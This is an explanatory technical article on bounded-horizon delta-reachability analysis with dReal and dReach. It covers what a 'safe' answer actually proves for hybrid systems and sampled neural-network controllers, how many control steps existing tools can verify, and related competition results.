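# What bounded-horizon delta-reachability establishes about the safety of learned controllers

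## What are delta-reachability and learned controllers?

Delta-reachability analysis uses a computer to check whether a system that mixes continuous motion with sudden switches can reach an unsafe state. It checks a mathematical model of the system over a fixed number of switches and a fixed stretch of time, allowing a small numerical slack, delta, that the user chooses. A group around Sicun Gao and Edmund Clarke at Carnegie Mellon University developed the theory and tools between 2012 and 2015. A learned controller is a trained neural network that takes in measurements from a physical system and outputs commands to steer it. Delta-reachability analysis can be applied to learned controllers because its theory covers the kind of equations that neural networks use.

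### Plant, controller and closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system, such as a heated room or a drone, the plant, and use differential equations to describe how it changes over time. The plant's state is the set of numbers those equations track, such as the room's temperature or the drone's position and speed. A controller maps measurements of the plant to a control input, which affects how the state changes next. The plant and controller together form the closed loop.

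A closed loop with a neural network in it can be very small. For example, the plant's state can be a single number x that follows dx/dt = x + u, where u is the control input. With u = 0, x moves away from zero exponentially unless it starts there. The controller can be one neuron, u = −2 tanh(x), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. At x = 1, the neuron outputs about −1.52, so x shrinks at a rate of about 0.52. At x = 3, the output is close to its lower limit of −2, which is too weak to stop x from growing. It grows at a rate of about 1 at first and passes 5 after roughly 1.1 time units. If |x| ≥ 5 counts as a crash, whether this loop is safe depends on where x may start.

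A safety question needs a model, an initial set (the states where the system may start) and an unsafe set. *Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual definition, that a system is safe if it cannot reach an unsafe state from any state in the initial set. This definition has no time limit, so a system that can reach an unsafe state is unsafe however long that takes.

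### Hybrid automata

Many controllers switch between modes, and the plant follows a different equation in each. The standard model for such a system is the hybrid automaton, which Henzinger (1996) explains in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* with the example of a thermostat. In mode Off, the temperature x falls with dx/dt = −0.1x, and in mode On it rises with dx/dt = 5 − 0.1x. Initially, the heater is off and the temperature is 20 degrees. Continuous motion within a mode is called a flow, and a switch between modes is called a jump.

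The automaton may jump from Off to On as soon as x is below 19, and it must jump before x drops below 18, because mode Off requires x ≥ 18 (its mode invariant). So the heater can come on at any time between 0.51 and 1.05 time units after the start. Mode On works the same way, with 21 and 22 degrees. The automaton has infinitely many possible runs, and a safety check has to cover them all.

A mode invariant is easy to confuse with an invariant set, which is a set of states that no trajectory starting in it ever leaves. The modeller writes a mode invariant into the model, whereas the claim that a set is invariant needs a proof.

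Controllers that run on a computer often act at fixed intervals. Bae, Kong and Gao (2015), in *SMT Encoding of Hybrid Systems in dReal*, model a water tank whose controller sets the pump on or off once per period T. They add a timer that grows at rate 1. The mode invariant keeps the timer between 0 and T, and every jump requires the timer to equal T and resets it to zero. So the automaton jumps once per period, even if the pump's setting doesn't change. A sampled neural controller can be modelled the same way. Each jump evaluates the network, and the output then stays constant until the next jump, one control period later.

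### A run written as a formula

Suppose that 21.5 degrees and above is unsafe for the thermostat. Is there a run with exactly one jump that ends there? Such a run comes down to four numbers: the time t₀ in mode Off, the temperature y at the jump, the time t₁ in mode On and the final temperature z. They have to satisfy

y = 20·e^(−0.1·t₀), y < 19, z = 50 − (50 − y)·e^(−0.1·t₁), z ≥ 21.5,

and the mode invariants have to hold throughout both flows. Any solution is a run into the unsafe set. One solution is t₀ = 0.6 and t₁ = 0.9: the room cools to 18.84 degrees and then warms to 21.52. Had the unsafe set begun at 23 degrees, there would be no solution, since the mode invariant of On stops at 22, and the lack of a solution would prove that no run with one jump is unsafe.

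Bounded model checking does this for systems in general. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, write the formula for n steps as

there exist x₀, …, xₙ such that Init(x₀), Trans(x₀, x₁), …, Trans(xₙ₋₁, xₙ) and Unsafe(xₙ),

where Init describes the initial set and Trans relates each state to its possible successors. A program then searches for a solution. For formulas that combine logical connectives with arithmetic, such a program is an SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories). If it finds nothing for n = 0, the user moves on to n = 1, and so on up to a limit.

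Few differential equations have a closed-form solution like the thermostat's. The formula for a general hybrid automaton therefore keeps each flow as a constraint relating its start state, duration and end state, and leaves the integral to the solver. Mode invariants add conditions that must hold "for all times between 0 and t". In *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014) define the resulting question, (k, M)-bounded reachability, as whether the automaton can reach an unsafe state with at most k jumps when each flow lasts at most M. These two limits together are the horizon.

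### Why exact solving fails, and what delta changes

Doyen and colleagues report that, without a bounded horizon, safety is undecidable even for rectangular automata, a crude model in which each mode only confines the speed of every variable to a fixed interval. Undecidable means that no algorithm returns the right answer for every such automaton.

In *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time*, Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues (2011) proved that reachability remains undecidable even with a time limit for rectangular automata whose variables can both rise and fall. Because a run can make any number of jumps in a bounded time, they could encode the steps of an arbitrary computation. Their theorem is a precise version of a claim that papers on hybrid systems often make without qualification, that bounded reachability is undecidable for simple automata. If the number of jumps is also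 limited, reachability for rectangular automata can be expressed as a formula about adding real numbers, which algorithms can decide.

Nonlinear functions can make the problem undecidable again. In a companion paper, *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) recall that no algorithm can decide every formula built from addition, multiplication and sine, because the evenly spaced zeros of sine pick out the whole numbers, and equations in whole numbers are undecidable. Confining the variables to bounded ranges does not help in general. For any computer program, they define a number a that is 0 if the program runs forever and 2^(1−s) if it halts at step s. Running the program for long enough gives a good approximation of a. But no algorithm can always tell whether a is exactly 0, because it could then also tell whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

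If we loosen the equation a = 0 to |a| ≤ 0.001, we only need to run the program for ten steps. If it halts by then, a is not 0. Otherwise, a is at most 2^(−10), which is below 0.001, so the loosened equation holds. We can give a true answer in both cases, but in the second case we don't learn whether a is 0 or just very small.

Gao and colleagues prove that this approach works for every formula whose variables have bounded ranges and whose functions are computable, meaning that a machine can approximate their values to any precision. For a chosen positive delta, the loosened formula replaces every equation f = 0 with |f| ≤ delta and relaxes the inequalities accordingly. An algorithm can then always stop and correctly report either that the exact formula has no solution or that the loosened formula has one. If both are true, it may report either.

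Their proof is short enough to sketch for a single equation f = 0:

1. Lay a grid over the ranges of the variables, so fine that f changes by less than delta/4 between any point and some nearby grid point.
2. Compute f at every grid point with an error below delta/8.
3. If some computed value is smaller than delta/2 in size, the true value there is below 5/8 of delta, so the loosened equation has a solution.
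4. If no computed value is that small, f is at least 3/8 of delta in size at every grid point, hence at least delta/8 everywhere, and f = 0 has no solution.

Bounded ranges keep the grid finite, and delta determines when the algorithm stops refining it. Gao and colleagues show that, in the general setting, the problem becomes undecidable again if either one is dropped.

For a reachability formula, the first answer is called "bounded safe" and applies to the exact model, while the second is called "delta-unsafe" and applies to the loosened model.

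### dReal and dReach

The grid algorithm is impractical. One formula for a heart model with three jumps has 53 variables, so ten grid points for each would require 10^53 evaluations. The solver dReal works with boxes of values instead. It computes the range a function can take over a whole box, discards the parts that cannot contain a solution, splits what remains and repeats. For example, given x = y² with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4, it can discard every y above 2 in one step, because the squares are larger than any allowed x. A second component handles the logical structure of the formula, such as the order of the jumps, and a third encloses the solutions of differential equations in boxes.

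dReach is the front end that turns a hybrid automaton into formulas for dReal. According to Kong, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *dReach*, the user supplies a model file, a limit on the number of jumps (3 by default) and delta (0.001 by default). The model file lists the modes with their flows, jumps and mode invariants, the initial set, the unsafe set as a "goal", a longest duration for flows and a bounded range for every variable. These ranges form the state box, and the solver does not look outside it. What comes back is either "unreachable", with a partial proof, or "delta-reachable", with a trajectory that the user can plot.

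The dReal project page gives the example of a bouncing ball with air drag. The ball starts at rest at a height of 5 or more, and dReach is used to check whether it can be falling at a height of at least 0.45 after exactly ten jumps between modes. dReach returns a trajectory that starts at a height between 8.721 and 8.730 and reaches that state after five bounces. In the version of the model that Kong and colleagues printed in the tool paper, the drag term has the wrong sign in both modes, so the air speeds the ball up. dReach would analyse that version in the same way, because it works only from the equations it is given.

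The applications of those years were biomedical and robotic. In 2014, Gao and colleagues tested dReach on models of atrial fibrillation, prostate cancer treatment, an electronic oscillator, a quadcopter and a bouncing ball, with delta between 0.001 and 0.01. The longest heart run, with 8 modes and 23 jumps, took 135 seconds. The cancer model took about six minutes for only two jumps, so the number of jumps is a poor guide to difficulty. They also report that dReach did not finish in reasonable time on a system of three fairly simple differential equations, which Flow*, a tool that computes an enclosure of all reachable states, handled efficiently. Run time also depends heavily on how the formula is written. For two connected water tanks and a bound of 3, Bae and colleagues cut the time from 22,688 seconds to 8 with a more compact encoding.

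### Where neural networks fit in

None of these benchmarks contains a neural network, but the language could already express one. A network is a composition of simple functions. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies an activation function to each sum. Common activation functions include the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)); tanh, which is a stretched and shifted sigmoid; and ReLU, max(0, z). Gao and colleagues count addition, multiplication, the exponential function and the maximum of two numbers among the computable functions, and compositions of computable functions are also computable, so networks with these activations qualify. The heart model already has a sigmoid in one of its differential equations, where it describes a biological switch. To the solver, a neuron in a control loop is the same kind of term, with trained weights.

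This makes the method a precedent for checking neural controllers, but only in principle. The theorem guarantees that the algorithm stops, but its worst-case running time is exponential. There are more favourable complexity results. For example, deciding a loosened formula with exponentials and sine is NP-complete, about as hard as the classic puzzles of propositional logic. But these results assume a limit on how deeply functions nest inside one another, and deep networks are built by nesting many functions.

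The one-neuron loop poses no such difficulty. It needs one mode, the flow dx/dt = x − 2 tanh(x), a range for x that extends beyond 5 on both sides, an initial set and a time limit. With a limit of 10 time units, dReach can check whether any start in the initial set leads to |x| ≥ 5 by then. But controllers usually run for longer than that, and safety in the sense of Doyen and colleagues covers every later moment as well. Some methods aim to establish safety for all time directly, including barrier certificates, which are functions of the state whose zero level no trajectory can cross towards the unsafe set. The remaining question is what a bounded answer implies about a controller that is meant to run without a fixed end.

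## What exactly does a "safe" answer assert?

dReach reports "unreachable" when dReal finds that certain formulas have no solution, so what the answer covers depends on what those formulas contain. Gao and colleagues define them in their 2014 paper. For a number of jumps k and a longest flow M, the formula Reach(k, M) reads, with the choice of modes left out:

there exist x₀, y₀, …, xₖ, yₖ in X and t₀, …, tₖ between 0 and M such that
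Init(x₀), Flow(x₀, y₀, t₀), Jump(y₀, x₁), Flow(x₁, y₁, t₁), …, Flow(xₖ, yₖ, tₖ) and Unsafe(yₖ).

X is the state box. Each flow has a start state xᵢ, an end state yᵢ and a duration tᵢ. Each jump links the end of one flow to the start of the next, so a run with k jumps has k + 1 flows. Yes-or-no variables pick one mode per flow and ensure that a jump into a mode leads to that mode's flow. The formula's size grows linearly with k. A bouncing ball needs six numbers per flow (height and speed at both ends, the duration and the mode), which makes 66 for ten jumps and 126 for twenty. dReach solved these two cases in 8 and 39 seconds.

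The full formula also requires the mode invariant to hold at every moment of every flow. Checking only the start and end of a flow can miss a violation in between. For example, a ball thrown up from the floor of a room 2 metres high starts and ends below the ceiling, even if the equations carry it to 3 metres on the way. In *Quantifier-free encoding of invariants for hybrid systems*, Cimatti, Mover and Tonetta point out that checking the two ends is enough only in special cases, such as straight-line motion at constant speed inside a convex region.

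### One formula for each number of jumps

The unsafe condition applies only to yₖ, the end of the last flow. The solver may choose any duration for that flow, so the check covers every moment of it, but not the earlier flows. Suppose a drone crosses a no-fly zone after its first jump and stays out of the zone from the second jump on. This run gives a solution of Reach(1, M), but not of Reach(2, M) or Reach(3, M).

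The formula Reach(k, M) covers only runs with exactly k jumps, so proving safety for up to k jumps requires refuting every formula from Reach(0, M) to Reach(k, M). *Delta-Complete Reachability Analysis (Part I)* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2013) solves a single formula in its proof and infers that smaller numbers of jumps are safe too. That formula lists the unsafe condition once for every number from 0 to k, but each entry refers to the last state, so the formula does not cover runs with fewer jumps. The 2014 proof solves all k + 1 formulas.

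Bae and colleagues start from 0 jumps, but dReach also lets the user set a lower limit. The example command on the dReal project page sets both the lower and upper limits to 10, so if it had returned "unreachable", the answer would have covered only runs with exactly ten jumps.

### Time per flow and total time

M limits each flow separately. The 2014 definition adds up the durations t₀ to tₖ, each at most M, so a run within the horizon can last up to (k + 1)M.

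The dReal project page instead says that "safe" means the system cannot reach the unsafe set "in n steps within time T". The model file on the same page declares the time variable per mode, although this wording sounds like a limit on total time. The formula generated from the file limits each of eleven durations to 3, so runs with ten jumps can last up to 33 time units. A claim of safety within a total time of 3 would still be true, but weaker than what the solver checked. *Command Line Options*, the manual page of a related tool, STLmc, avoids the ambiguity by listing separate options for total time and time spent in a mode.

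The amount of time that a "safe" answer covers depends on the run, so the answer does not cover time (k + 1)M for every run. A run that jumps in quick succession uses up its k jumps early, and a run that stays in its first mode for longer than M leaves the horizon at M. A sampled neural controller jumps at fixed times, so its horizon is easy to convert into seconds.

### What delta loosens

Gao and colleagues loosen a formula by replacing each inequality f ≥ 0 with f ≥ −delta, which they call delta-weakening. They apply it to the initial set, the flows, the jumps, the mode invariants and the unsafe set. For a ball that lands at height 0 and rebounds with a fixed fraction of its speed, the loosened jump allows a landing anywhere within delta of the floor and a rebound speed that is off by up to delta. Delta-weakening does not change the state box or the limit M.

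Every solution of the exact formula also solves the loosened one, but the loosened formula can have other solutions too. A "bounded safe" answer therefore means that the exact formula has no solution. A "delta-unsafe" answer may reflect a real failure or a near miss.

The one-neuron example, dx/dt = x − 2 tanh(x) with |x| ≥ 5 unsafe, has a near miss when x starts between −3 and 3, no jumps are allowed and M is 1.09. From the worst start, 3 (or −3, by symmetry), x reaches about 4.982 by the end. This is 0.018 short of the unsafe set, so the exact formula has no solution. With delta = 0.01, the loosened model may start at 3.01, which adds about 0.03 by the end because the plant amplifies differences. Its end state may also differ from the true one by 0.01, and the unsafe set now begins at 4.99. These allowances total about 0.05, which is more than the 0.018 gap, so the loosened formula has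 a solution.

Both answers are true here, and the solver must be free to return either. Always returning "safe" in such cases would require deciding whether the exact formula has a solution, which no algorithm can do in general.

If the user halves delta to 0.005, the slack is about 0.025 and the solver may still return either answer. Halving it again to 0.0025 reduces the slack to about 0.012, which is less than the gap, so the solver has to return "bounded safe". If M were 1.1 instead, x would reach 5 (at about 1.096), and the solver would return "delta-unsafe" for every delta. Halving delta can therefore replace a "delta-unsafe" answer with a proof of safety, but no number of "delta-unsafe" answers proves a failure. Proving a failure requires a separate argument, such as a simulation from the reported start with guaranteed error bounds.

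Halving delta may also never settle some cases. If only |x| > 5 counts as unsafe and x first reaches 5 exactly at time M, the exact formula has no solution but every loosened formula has one. In their 2012 paper on decidability, Gao and colleagues call a formula delta-robust if loosening it by delta does not change whether it is true, and they prove that their algorithm decides such formulas exactly. They also prove that, in a language with addition, multiplication and sine, no algorithm can tell in general whether a formula is delta-robust, so there is no general rule for when to stop halving.

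The theorem that an algorithm always stops with a true answer extends to hybrid automata, for any k and M, with one extra condition on the mode invariants (see below). Gao and colleagues also classify how hard the problem is. If polynomial-time algorithms can approximate the functions in the formulas, the problem is in NP without mode invariants. With them, it is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, because invariants add a "for all times" after the "there exist" in the formula. For flows given by differential equations, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

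A smaller delta raises the worst-case running time, but the increase can be small in practice. Reducing delta from 0.005 to 0.002 for the prostate cancer model raised the running time from 346 to 363 seconds, and the answer was "delta-unsafe" both times.

### Should a delta-unsafe system count as unsafe?

Gao and colleagues argue that systems with this answer "should indeed be regarded as unsafe" if delta is reasonable, because no physical system avoids small perturbations. The near miss above supports their argument. With delta = 0.01, the alarm is false for the exact model. But a start at 3.006 would lead to a crash within the time limit, and an engineer who knows the starting state only to within 0.01 cannot rule out that start.

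Delta changes the text of the formulas and does not model any particular disturbance. If the modeller measures distance in metres, a delta of 0.01 is a centimetre; in kilometres, it is ten metres. The same number also applies to speeds, temperatures and timers. The loosened model can also do things that no disturbance would cause. In a bouncing-ball model, for example, the ball may gain up to delta in both height and speed at every bounce, and these gains add up. The example command on the dReal project page uses a delta of 0.1 for a target height of 0.45, which is hardly a small perturbation.

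A "safe" answer does not guarantee any margin. In a talk on dReach, Kong and colleagues summarize their method as "δ-reachability analysis checks robustness which implies safety." This would be right if the solver had to report a possible violation whenever the loosened formula has a solution, but the theorem does not require that. For the near miss with delta = 0.01, the solver may answer "bounded safe", and the engineer would not learn about the start at 3.006.

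A modeller can make a "safe" answer guarantee a safety margin by writing the margin into the model. If the initial set goes up to 3.01 and the unsafe set begins at 4.99, a "safe" answer covers the margin exactly, in units the modeller has chosen for each variable. Treating every alarm as a failure is still a sensible policy for a safety-critical system, even though some alarms will be false and an alarm is not evidence that the system fails.

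### What the exact answer assumes

A "safe" answer has no delta error, but it still depends on assumptions, and the state box is probably the easiest to overlook. Gao and colleagues define a trajectory as a path inside X, so a path that leaves the box does not count, even if it later hits the unsafe set. If the user of the one-neuron example declares that x lies between −4 and 4, no state with |x| ≥ 5 exists in the model, and the answer is "safe" even for a start at 3, which in reality leads to a crash. Loosening doesn't help, because it doesn't change the box. But the user can declare the edge of the box unsafe and run dReach again. If the answer is "safe" and no jump can skip over the edge, no trajectory leaves the box within the horizon.

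The theorem's condition on mode invariants matters when a flow is nondeterministic, meaning that one starting state can lead to several states after the same amount of time. Suppose x starts at 0, a disturbance can push it up or down at any speed up to 1, the mode invariant is x ≤ 0.5, and the unsafe set is x ≤ −0.9. A steady downward push at speed 1 makes x unsafe after 0.9 time units without violating the mode invariant. But the formula requires every state that x could have reached by a given time to satisfy the invariant, and after 0.5 time units some of these states are above 0.5. The formula therefore rules out all flows longer than 0.5 time units, including the dangerous one, so a "safe" answer would be false.

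Gao and colleagues exclude such models. Their theorem requires that, at any given time, the states a flow could have reached from a given start either all satisfy the mode invariant or all violate it. Flows without disturbances meet this condition automatically. In the general case, the formula would have to quantify over whole trajectories instead of states, and they conjecture that their logic cannot fully express this. Their 2013 report contained an encoding for nondeterministic flows, but the 2014 paper omits it.

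The answer also depends on the equations for the plant, as any proof about a model does. For a learned controller, the network in the formula also differs from the network on the chip. The formula uses real numbers, with exact weights and the exact tanh, while a computer rounds at every step. Delta does not cover this rounding, because "safe" is a statement about the exact formula.

In the near miss above, a constant error of 0.01 in the neuron's output would carry x past 5 within the time limit. Ordinary floating-point errors in a single neuron are far smaller, but errors from coarse number formats and large networks need checking. To cover such errors, the modeller can add an error term with a fixed range to the control input. If the controller is sampled, the error can be chosen at each jump and held constant until the next, so the flow stays deterministic and the theorem still applies.

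Finally, the solver has to be correct. Its method is designed to avoid wrongly returning "unsatisfiable". Gao, Kong and Clarke, in *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs*, require each pruning step to keep every real solution in the box. For differential equations, the solver prunes from the start states to the end states and back, and also narrows the possible durations. It returns "unsatisfiable" only when no box is left, and "satisfiable" when it finds a box so small that the computed range of every constraint is narrower than delta. Such a box need not contain an exact solution.

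These computations all use ordinary double-precision arithmetic. *δ-Complete Decision Procedure and dReal* (Zufferey, 2016) reports that the solver accounts for rounding errors and relies on two libraries, IBEX and CAPD. A bug in either library could produce a false "safe" answer. A complete proof that a separate program could check would reduce this risk, but dReach produces only partial proofs.

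### Safe because nothing happens

If the constraints contradict each other, the model has no runs, so the formula has no solution. dReach then returns "unreachable" for every unsafe set, and the safety claim is vacuously true.

A small mistake in the model can cause this. Gao and colleagues (2014) print a bouncing-ball example whose falling mode has the invariant v ≥ 0, where v is the rate at which the height changes. The ball starts at height 10 and can jump to the other mode only at height 0. Its height can never decrease, so it never lands, and Reach(k, M) has no solution for any k ≥ 1. They must have used a different file in their experiments, because their ball benchmarks returned trajectories with 10 and 20 jumps.

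A quick way to test whether a model has any runs with k jumps is to replace the unsafe set with a condition that every state satisfies. If dReach still reports the condition as unreachable after k jumps, the model has no such runs. Tools for digital hardware have the same problem, and a checker in Libre-Chip's code repository has an option called "presat" that first looks for contradictions among the assumptions. The absence of runs isn't always a mistake, because some systems stop jumping after a while and leave nothing to check at that depth.

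### The bouncing-ball file

The bouncing-ball model file in the dReach paper by Kong and colleagues illustrates most of these points. Height ranges from 0 to 15, speed from −18 to 18, and each mode lasts at most 3 time units. The ball starts at rest, in falling mode, at a height of at least 5. It switches to rising mode when it lands, keeping 90% of its speed, and back to falling mode at the top of its bounce. The goal is to be in falling mode at a height of at least 0.45. With the default limit of 3 jumps and a delta of 0.001, dReach checks runs of up to 12 time units.

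The question as printed is trivial because the ball already satisfies the goal at the start, so dReach would report "delta-reachable" for 0 jumps. To learn anything about bounces, the user has to raise the lower limit on jumps or change the goal.

The wrong drag signs in the printed file now matter as well. A ball that has reached speed s has fallen ln(1 + 0.45s²/9.8)/0.9, which comes to 3.07 for s = 18. So the ball reaches the edge of the state box after about 0.63 time units, at a height of at least 1.93. No run in the file ever lands. If we reverse the signs so that the air slows the ball, its speed stays below 4.7 and it bounces as expected:

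| Jumps | Final mode | Goal reachable in the file as printed? | Goal reachable with the signs reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | falling | yes, at the start | yes, at the start |
| 1 | rising | no, no run lands | no, wrong mode |
| 2 | falling | no, no run lands | yes, the ball rises to about 0.66 |
| 3 | rising | no, no run lands | no, wrong mode |
| 4 | falling | no, no run lands | no, the ball rises to about 0.34 |

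For two jumps, a correct solver would have to report "unreachable" for the printed file, even though a ball with ordinary drag reaches the goal. The answer would be exact but useless, because the file describes a model without bounces.

If we reverse the signs and replace the goal with "rising, at a height of at least 1", dReach should report "unreachable" with its default settings. This means that a ball released at rest from a height between 5 and about 12.46 does not rise to 1 on its first or second rebound. Balls released from higher up, to the state box's limit of 15, take longer than 3 time units to land, so the answer covers only their first 3 time units of falling. The answer does not cover the third rebound of any ball. We know that the third rebound is lower than the second because the ball loses energy, but that is an argument about all later bounces, and dReach has not checked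 it.

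## How much operating time do the limits cover for a sampled neural network?

In the timer model of Bae and colleagues, each flow lasts one control period T. The initial condition includes the network's first output, so a run with k jumps lasts (k + 1)T.

With a sampling period of T = 0.1 s, dReach's default limit of 3 jumps covers 0.4 s. Covering ten seconds, or 100 periods, takes 99 jumps, and at 50 Hz it takes 499. Mode switches in the plant also count toward the limit. If a walking robot's feet touch down 20 times in those ten seconds, and each touchdown is a jump, the limit at T = 0.1 s has to be 119.

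The default limit of 3 jumps would miss the crash in the one-neuron example. Suppose the controller samples x every 0.1 s and holds u = −2 tanh(x) between samples. Each period takes x to about 1.105x − 0.210 tanh(x). From a start at 3, x is only about 3.50 after 0.4 s, so dReach would return "unreachable". But x passes 5 during the eleventh period, so a limit of 10 jumps would find the crash.

A time limit M of at least T has no effect here, because the mode invariant ends every flow when the timer reaches T. If M is below T, no flow lasts long enough to trigger a jump, so the formulas for one or more jumps have no solution. dReach could then misleadingly report "unreachable" for 99 jumps, although it has checked only part of the first period.

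### Controllers that wait for an event

If a controller acts only when a measurement crosses a threshold, the time that k jumps cover depends on how quickly the crossings can follow one another. The thermostat has to warm the room from 19 to 21 degrees before it can switch off, and let it cool back to 19 before it can switch on again. Each cycle takes at least 1.67 time units, so ten jumps always cover at least 7.8. With a single threshold at 20 degrees, there would be no limit on how quickly the heater could switch on and off, and no number of jumps would guarantee any amount of time.

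Jumps can also crowd together in a model with no such freedom. For example, if a ball falls from 5 metres without air resistance and keeps half its speed at each bounce, each bounce lasts half as long as the one before. If landings and turning points both count as jumps, the first ten take 2.94 s and the infinitely many after them fit into the next 0.1 s. This is called Zeno behaviour. No run with finitely many jumps gets past 3.03 s, after which a real ball would lie on the floor. A "safe" answer therefore doesn't cover later times, however large k is.

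A fixed control period prevents the controller's own jumps from occurring arbitrarily close together, but not the plant's. For an event-triggered controller, the designer needs a separate proof that some minimum time d passes between jumps. Then k jumps cover at least about k·d of operating time.

### How deep dReach has gone

The experiments that Gao and colleagues published in 2014 indicate roughly what depths dReach could handle. The last column converts each number of jumps into the time it would cover for a controller with a period of 0.1 s.

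| Model | Jumps | Variables | Answer | Run time | Time covered at T = 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, 8 modes | 7 | 101 | trajectory found | 10.5 s | 0.8 s |
| Heart, 8 modes | 23 | 293 | trajectory found | 135 s | 2.4 s |
| Oscillator | 11 | 174 | no solution | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| Quadcopter | 3 | 161 | trajectory found | 13.8 s | 0.4 s |
| Quadcopter | 3 | 161 | no solution | 2.8 s | 0.4 s |
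| Bouncing ball | 10 | 66 | trajectory found | 8.1 s | 1.1 s |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | 126 | trajectory found | 39.2 s | 2.1 s |

The deepest run, with 23 jumps, found a trajectory, so it did not prove safety. The deepest proof of safety in the experiments has 11 jumps, and the other five proofs have 3 each. The 11-jump proof took only a second, so 11 jumps was probably not dReach's limit.

More recent tests went further on simpler systems. In *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems*, Kundu, Sarkar and Ray (2025) ran dReach with a limit of 20 minutes and 16 GB of memory. For a nuclear reactor model in which every variable changes at a constant rate, it proved safety for 30 jumps in 23.5 seconds with five control rods and in 367 seconds with six. It ran out of memory with seven rods, and also at 8 jumps on a model of four moving objects with linear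 differential equations. Thirty jumps would cover 3.1 s at a sampling period of 0.1 s, but these models have no neural network.

### Why each extra period costs more

Each control period adds another copy of the network and another flow to the formula. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons has 192 activation functions, so the formula for 99 jumps, which contains 100 copies of the network, has 19,200. dReach also has to refute the formulas for 0 to 98 jumps, which brings the total to 5,050 copies.

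The search grows faster than the formula because every period adds variables that may need splitting, and ten rounds of splitting can turn one box into 1,024. In the 2014 experiments, going from 7 to 23 jumps on the heart model roughly tripled the number of variables but multiplied the run time by 13.

Enclosures also tend to widen from one period to the next. Suppose x starts between 0.9 and 1.1 in the sampled one-neuron loop. After ten periods, the true range has narrowed to 0.40 to 0.56. A crude tool that stores only a range for x and a range for u at each period gives −0.23 to 1.32 instead, because it has to allow for the highest x occurring with the output for the lowest x, which never happens. Its range reaches 5 in the nineteenth period, and after that the tool can no longer prove safety, although every real trajectory is heading for zero.

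Better tools track how u depends on x, or split the initial set and follow each piece separately. Both methods slow the widening but require more computation.

Faster sampling makes this worse, because the same stretch of time contains more steps. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) tested this on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. It divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed the cells from which the aircraft is sure to stay on the runway. The paper's fixed-period method, which rounds the reachable states outward to whole cells after every step, succeeded for 90% of the cells at 1 Hz, 76% at 10 Hz and none at 100 Hz. These results are not full proofs, because they rely on estimated error bounds for the network that verification tools could neither confirm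 nor refute for about 80% of the cells. Engineers usually sample faster to get better control, but in this test doing so made safety harder to verify.

### Horizons reached for neural controllers

A yearly competition for neural network control systems, part of the ARCH workshop, gives the best overview of what finite-horizon tools can do. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach attempted 12 benchmarks. dReach did not take part. The four tools compute enclosures of all reachable states, step by step. If an enclosure stays clear of the unsafe set, the model is safe up to the horizon, which is also what dReach's "bounded safe" means.

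| System | Hidden layers | Initial set | Control steps | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 × 20 neurons | cars 79 to 100 m apart, each speed known to within 0.2 m/s | 50 (5 s) | proved by four tools |
| Cart with a rotating arm | 3 layers | a range of 0.1 for each of 4 variables | 20 (20 s) | proved by three tools |
| Unicycle reaching a goal | 1 × 500 | ranges of 0.05 for position, 0.01 for angle and speed | 50 (10 s) | proved by three tools |
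| Quadrotor reaching a height | 3 × 64 | positions and velocities within ±0.4, angles 0 | 50 (5 s) | proved by two tools |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | positions 70 to 106 m, velocities within ±0.28 m/s | 40 (40 s) | open |
| Pole balanced on a cart | at most 1,000 neurons in all | position and angle within ±0.1, their rates within ±0.05 | 500 (10 s) | proved by one tool, for a smaller initial set |

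The longest proofs for the full initial sets cover 50 control steps, which would be 49 jumps in dReach. The rotating-arm proof covers 20 s, but only because its network acts once per second.

Pole balancing is the only case with hundreds of steps. CORA proved that the controller keeps the pole balanced from 8 to 10 seconds after the start, but it had to shrink each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail on this case because of the high control frequency.

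The size of the initial set matters equally for the quadrotor. CORA took 33 seconds on the full set. CROWN-Reach split the set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, while JuliaReach succeeded only after each initial range was made a hundred times narrower. For the docking spacecraft, CORA's simulations looked stable, but its enclosure of the reachable states grew too large to prove safety. JuliaReach could prove safety if the starting velocities were halved.

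The benchmarks fix these horizons in advance, so they are not the longest the tools could manage. CORA needed about 3 seconds for the cruise control, so it might well handle more than 50 steps. Still, progress has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes results close to the previous year's on the same 12 benchmarks, and the list of solved cases almost didn't change in the 2026 round. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach cut its time for a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

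Checking a short horizon can still be enough to show that a controller is unsafe. The airplane controller in the competition leaves its safe set within seven control periods, or 0.7 s. Covering that time in dReach would take 6 jumps, twice the default.

The model also has to include the control period. Immrax treats the network as acting continuously. For a single pendulum whose controller acts every 0.05 s, the other three tools proved that the pendulum reaches the required range of angles in time and stays there for the rest of the 1 s horizon. With the same network acting continuously, immrax found an initial state from which the pendulum reaches that range too late.

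### Training a controller for a longer proof

The competition tools take the network as given. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, instead train the network so that a tool can prove it safe for K steps. They divide the initial set into cells and start with a horizon of one step. A verifier encloses the states reachable from each cell, and they train the network further on any cell whose enclosure touches the unsafe set. The training objective adds a penalty for this overlap to the usual reward and safety terms, so the network learns to keep both its trajectories and their enclosures out of the unsafe set. They then extend the horizon by one step. They keep cells that came close to failing in memory, because a change that helps at a later step could undo the proof for an earlier one.

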